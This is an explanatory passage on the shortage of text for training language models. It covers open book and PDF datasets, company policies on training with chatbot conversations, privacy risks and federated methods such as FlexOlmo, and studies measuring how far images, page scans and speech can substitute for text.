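A million books at 125,000 tokens each contain 125 billion tokens, more than twelve times as many as the reported YouTube transcripts. The sizes of open collections are more certain. Institutional Books, which Harvard researchers released in 2025, holds 242 billion tokens from 983,004 scanned library volumes. FinePDFs, which the AI company Hugging Face released the same year, holds about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million PDF files on the public web, a source that most earlier web datasets had left out. Hugging Face extracted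 the embedded text where it could and used optical character recognition on the rest. FinePDFs is a fifth the size of Llama 3's training dataset.

### Conversations with chatbots

Villalobos and colleagues doubted in 2024 that developers would train on private text at scale. Company policies have since moved toward allowing training on one kind of private text, users' conversations with chatbots. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train new models on people's chats and coding sessions with Claude unless they declined. The notice shown to existing users had the training setting on by default. Anthropic keeps data from users who allow training for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who refuse. Business customers are exempt.

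OpenAI has long trained on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, but excludes business data by default. Axios' *What AI knows about you* (2024) noted that OpenAI's policies depended on the type of customer and on whether the service was free or paid. Google also trains on consumers' Gemini chats by default. Meta trains on conversations with its AI assistant but says it does not use people's private messages with friends and family.

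Users' conversations with chatbots could supply a large volume of text. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and co-authors, reports that users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. At a guess of 50 tokens per message, that is about 47 trillion tokens a year, excluding the replies, which are AI-written. Many messages are short or repetitive, and developers may value them more for showing what people want than as additional text for pretraining.

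A policy also shows only that a company is allowed to train on chats. It doesn't show how many chats the company selects, or whether it uses them in pretraining or post-training.

### Company records and work files

Company email has been in training data for years, but only because US regulators published the emails of about 150 Enron employees after the energy company collapsed. The Pile, a training dataset, includes almost a gigabyte of them.

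*Wired* reported in January 2026, based on records from both companies, that OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI had asked contractors to upload real work from past or current jobs, such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to those records, OpenAI wanted to use the files to evaluate AI agents against human professionals. The records do not establish that OpenAI trained on the files.

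The instructions told contractors to remove confidential and personal information first. This puts a lot of trust in contractors, who may not know what a former employer considers secret and usually do not own the files. A licence from the company would solve that problem, but its clients and staff may also have rights in the contents.

### Privacy and data that stays with its owner

Training on private text goes against the expectations of the people who wrote it, and it also carries a technical risk because models can memorise parts of their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses word for word. A leak of public web text repeats something already online, but a leak of private email could make its contents public for the first time.

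The privacy safeguards that developers cite, letting users refuse training on their data and filtering out identifying details, both have gaps. Someone who allows training on a chat may have pasted in a friend's message or a colleague's medical history, and the friend or colleague had no choice. Filters find phone numbers easily, but a description of an unusual illness in a small town can identify someone without a name.

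Another approach leaves the data with its owners. FlexOlmo, a method the Allen Institute for AI published in July 2025, starts from a model trained on public text. Each data owner takes a copy, adds a module called an expert, and trains only the new parts, using its own data and computers. The owners then give their experts to the developer, who combines them into one model that chooses among them for each token. The experts can work together even if their owners never coordinated, because the public part of the model stays fixed during training. If an owner later withdraws, the developer removes that owner's expert without retraining the rest.

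The FlexOlmo paper tested models of up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks. Adding the experts gave an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model. The datasets, which included news, academic papers and Reddit posts, stood in for private collections, so the test shows that the method works technically, but not that hospitals or banks would take part.

Andrew Trask, the founder of the non-profit OpenMined, thinks methods like this could end the data shortage. In a 2025 proposal for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, he argued that the world has over a million times more data than developers train on, and that owners would share much more of it if they kept control over its use. He relies on an estimate that the world holds about 180 zettabytes of digital data. But the 3 quadrillion tokens of public and private text that Villalobos and colleagues counted would take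 up about 12 petabytes, less than a ten-millionth of that. Nearly all of the 180 zettabytes must therefore be other than text, such as video, machine logs and duplicate copies. Trask may be right that most data is out of developers' reach, but his ratio greatly overstates how much more language there is to learn from.

Data can still leak when owners keep it on their own systems and share only an expert, a part of a model trained on that data, because an expert can memorise text just as a whole model can. Owners can reduce the risk with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training example and adds random noise to the updates, but this makes the model worse. Google's one-billion-parameter VaultGemma, trained this way in 2025, performed about as well as models of similar size from five years earlier.

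## Experiments on whether images, video and sound can replace text

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, argues that sight supplies far more data than text. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and he assumes that each fibre carries about one byte a second. That gives

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

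A language model trained on 20 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each receives roughly half as much data. A person would need several hundred thousand years to read the same text.

The comparison depends heavily on its inputs. An earlier version of LeCun's calculation assumed ten bytes a second per fibre and came to 10¹⁵ bytes. Text datasets have also grown. *Caption First, VQA Second* (Zou, Ge and colleagues, 2026) puts the training data of Alibaba's Qwen3 at 36 trillion tokens, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which is about the same as LeCun's later figure for the child.

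Critics answer that bytes are a poor measure of information, because what we see is nearly identical from one moment to the next. LeCun replies that models need redundancy because they learn by predicting, and data without patterns is unpredictable. A harder objection is that people blind from birth learn language and reason well. They still have touch and hearing, but the two auditory nerves have only about 60,000 fibres, so at LeCun's rate these would carry about 3% as much data as the optic nerves.

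Blind people learn language, so language does not require sight. Sight might still help a machine, because machines evidently lack whatever allows a child to start talking after hearing a few tens of millions of words.

### Measuring what a non-text token is worth

To measure the substitution rate, suppose a model trained on D text tokens and V visual tokens reaches a certain text loss, and a text-only model of the same size needs D′ tokens to reach it. The rate is then

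(D′ − D) / V

At a rate of zero, the visual data does no harm to text ability but replaces no text.

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measured how much training on English text helped models that then learned Python code. Its measure, "effective data transferred", is the extra Python that a model without the English training would have needed to do equally well. This amount grew in proportion to F^0.18 × N^0.38, where F is the amount of Python and N is the number of parameters. Ten times as much Python therefore raised the transferred amount by only about half, so the transfer mattered most where Python was scarce. If video and text behave similarly, developers who already have trillions of tokens of text should expect little benefit from video.

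In 2023, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues fitted a scaling law to more than 250 training runs across seven modalities, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. For a model trained on modalities i and j, the loss is

L(i,j) = ½[L(i) + L(j)] − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

The first part is the average loss of two separate models. C is the synergy, the greatest possible benefit from combining the modalities, and the last two terms represent competition between them. Competition shrinks as the model and dataset grow, so a large enough model trained on both modalities should beat separate models. In a test of this prediction, a 30-billion-parameter model of speech and text did beat the corresponding separate models. But the formula has only one interaction term for each pair of modalities, so it can't show whether speech helped text or text helped speech.

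### Training with and without images

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) later measured the effect on text separately in *Beyond Language Modeling*, a paper LeCun co-wrote. They trained models from scratch that use 1.5 billion parameters for each token. The baseline used 520 billion tokens of web text. The others used the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images, or a mixture that also included robot navigation.

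Tong and colleagues compared perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. Adding video slightly lowered perplexity on text like the training data, but multimodal training slightly raised it on an unfamiliar collection of notes. Adding captioned images gave the worst text results of any mixture, which the team attributes to captions differing in style from ordinary web text.

These small changes are hard to interpret because more text would not have changed much either. Doubling the text would lower the perplexity of a model this size by only about 4%, based on the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for text. In separate runs by Tong and colleagues, a standard multimodal model was about 2% better than its text-only counterpart, while a mixture-of-experts version, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, was about 2% worse than its counterpart.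 The substitution rate was probably low, but this experiment can't distinguish a rate of zero from 0.2.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained pairs of models on the same 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of image-text material, in the same order. One model in each pair received the images. For the other, they replaced every piece of an image with a blank token and kept the accompanying words. The pairs came in six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters.

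The gap in text loss ranged from −0.095% to +0.128%, where a positive number favours images, and averaged −0.006%. If 50 billion of the 75 billion tokens were pieces of images, a rough calculation with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants gives a gap of about 0.5% at a substitution rate of 1. The largest gap in favour of images was a quarter of that. But these models predicted only text, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from learning to predict images.

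Average scores on 15 text benchmarks also stayed close. The models with images did better in coding, general understanding and commonsense reasoning, but Wu and colleagues did not repeat the runs to see whether the differences would persist. It isn't obvious why pictures would help with coding. An earlier paper by the same team, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), also found that text performance was broadly similar when the amount of text was the same.

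Training on images improved spatial reasoning, even when the questions were entirely in words. The largest model scored 44.25% on these tests when trained with images and 39.87% when trained without them. On Blocksworld, which asks for a sequence of moves to rearrange a stack of blocks, it scored 27.6% with images and 21.0% without. Increasing the model's size improved spatial reasoning more than adding images did. Among models trained without images, scores rose from 15.10% at the smallest size to 39.87% at the largest.

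Other kinds of data help a great deal with visual tasks. Tong and colleagues found that adding text improved image generation. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of general data also beat one trained on 100 billion tokens of such questions. In their navigation tests, performance levelled off once robot data made up 1% of training. These results support LeCun on his main concern, understanding the physical world, but they are much less useful to a developer who is short of text.

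### When images come with words

Much of the image data in these experiments includes text, so gains from captions can easily be mistaken for gains from the images. In a related experiment, Zou and colleagues used a model of about 3 billion parameters trained on about 100 billion tokens. In the baseline, 17% of the data was questions and answers about images. Replacing these with machine-written captions of the same images lowered the average score on multimodal tests from 0.602 to 0.597, and on text tests from 0.513 to 0.506.

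Zou and colleagues conclude that performance depends more on how much knowledge the data contains than on whether it takes the form of questions or captions. All versions used the same images, so the experiment can't show what a model learns from images without text.

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, come closest to publishing a substitution rate. Their formula for text loss can be written as

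L = L₀ + A/(D + wM)^α + penalty

where D is the number of text tokens and M the number of multimodal tokens. The exchange rate w is about 0.77 for documents with images among their paragraphs and 0.44 for captioned images. Both kinds of data contain text, which presumably accounts for much of their value. The penalty reflects how far the multimodal data pulls the model away from ordinary text.

That penalty can outweigh the gain. In one run, a 300-million-parameter model trained on about 56 billion tokens, 45% of them from captioned images mixed in from the start, ended with a text loss of 3.41. The paper's constants imply that the captioned images lowered the loss by about 0.02 through the exchange rate and raised it by about 0.06 through the penalty, and that the text alone would have given about 3.38. Adding the captioned images therefore had about the same effect on text loss as removing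 more than a quarter of the text, a net substitution rate of about −0.35. The same calculation for documents with images gives about +0.2.

Timing matters as well. When the team used all the text first and only captioned images afterwards, the text loss rose to 6.31.

### Evidence that images can crowd out text

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, also found a negative substitution rate. They ran 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models of up to 8.3 billion parameters and estimated how each modality affects the others. By their formula, adding 100 billion visual tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the effect of about 51 billion text tokens, a rate of about −0.5. That example goes well beyond their data, since their longest run used 200 billion tokens.

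Differences in design may explain why Tong and colleagues found so little interference. Khandelwal and colleagues trained on image-caption pairs, and their models generated images as sequences of tokens and used the same experts for text and images. Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate layers in part of the network, which improved results for both. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that such layers encourage synergy, and that data complexity largely determines whether modalities help each other or compete. The substitution rate therefore depends partly on model design, and better designs could raise it.

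If Epoch AI's central estimate of 440 trillion visual tokens is right, they would not delay the exhaustion of text by much, even at a good substitution rate. With 500 trillion tokens of text and datasets growing 2.4 times a year, the delay would be about 0.7 years at a rate of 1, where each visual token replaces one text token, and about five weeks at a rate of 0.1. A two-year delay would require a rate above 5. If the rate were negative, a developer interested only in text would leave the visual data out, and the exhaustion date would not change.

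The rates from experiments can't be used directly in this sum, because Epoch AI counts only 22 tokens per image and many models use hundreds. At 256 tokens per image and a rate of 0.1, each image would be worth about 26 text tokens, which is a rate slightly above 1 in Epoch AI's units.

### Training on pictures of pages

Images of printed pages have produced much better results. In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) continued training four existing models on scientific PDFs in two forms. One was text that software had extracted from the pages (about 80 billion tokens). The other was images of the same pages (about 20 billion tokens), with the models learning to predict each piece of the page from the pieces before it.

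All four models scored higher on text-only tests after training on the image version than after training on the text version. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 scored 79.3% after training on images and 76.2% after training on text. At face value, training on one visual token helped more than training on four text tokens.

The extracted text was a weak baseline, though. Qwen 3.5 had scored 77.8% on that test before either kind of training, so training on the extracted text made it worse. The image encoder had also been trained on other data beforehand. Images had the largest advantage for material full of figures, equations and tables, which text extraction often garbles, and no advantage for material that was mostly text.

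Page images therefore look like a better way to use documents that developers already have. Experiments with page images provide little evidence about the value of holiday photographs or street footage. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a scientific model, uses page images to complement ordinary text training.

### Learning language from sound

Speech should be able to replace text more easily than video can, because it consists of language. For *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) trained more than 50 models on speech alone and compared them with text models. In one test, the model had to assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. Scores rose in proportion to C^0.066 for text and C^0.021 for speech, where C is the amount of computation. An improvement that takes ten times the computation with text therefore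 takes 10^(0.066/0.021), or about 1,400 times, with speech. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, the corresponding figure for speech was about 500 times.

Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, caution that these figures may be too high, because Cuervo and Marxer kept the same training settings at every scale. But the 16-billion-parameter model they trained at Apple, on tens of millions of hours of conversation, also has limits. It produces expressive speech with several speakers and languages, but struggles to stay coherent for long.

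Ramapuram and colleagues say that scaling speech-only models further is impractical without a new method or adding text. They compare the language ability of current speech-only models to that of a three- or four-year-old. By LeCun's count, a child reaches that level within 16,000 waking hours.

Adding text can make speech models much better at language. Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, trained text models on sequences that switch between speech and its transcript. These models improved faster than speech-only ones as computation increased. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, found that a small speech model became much better at predicting text when ordinary web text made up just 2.5% of its training data. Above 5%, the model became worse at predicting audio.

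There is much less evidence that training on speech improves text ability, and Khandelwal and colleagues found no stable effect of audio on text. Models trained on both speech and text also tend to do worse on spoken tests than on written ones. In *Latent Speech-Text Transformer* (2025), a 1.8-billion-parameter model scored 46.3% on a written test of choosing the most plausible continuation and 39.0% on the spoken version.

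Training on raw audio also takes a lot of computation. Manakul and colleagues use 100 audio tokens per second of sound, or 360,000 per hour, while a transcript of an hour of speech has about 11,000 tokens. Training the same model on the recording therefore takes more than 30 times as much computation as training it on the transcript. A developer who wants to improve a model's text ability has good reason to transcribe the speech first.
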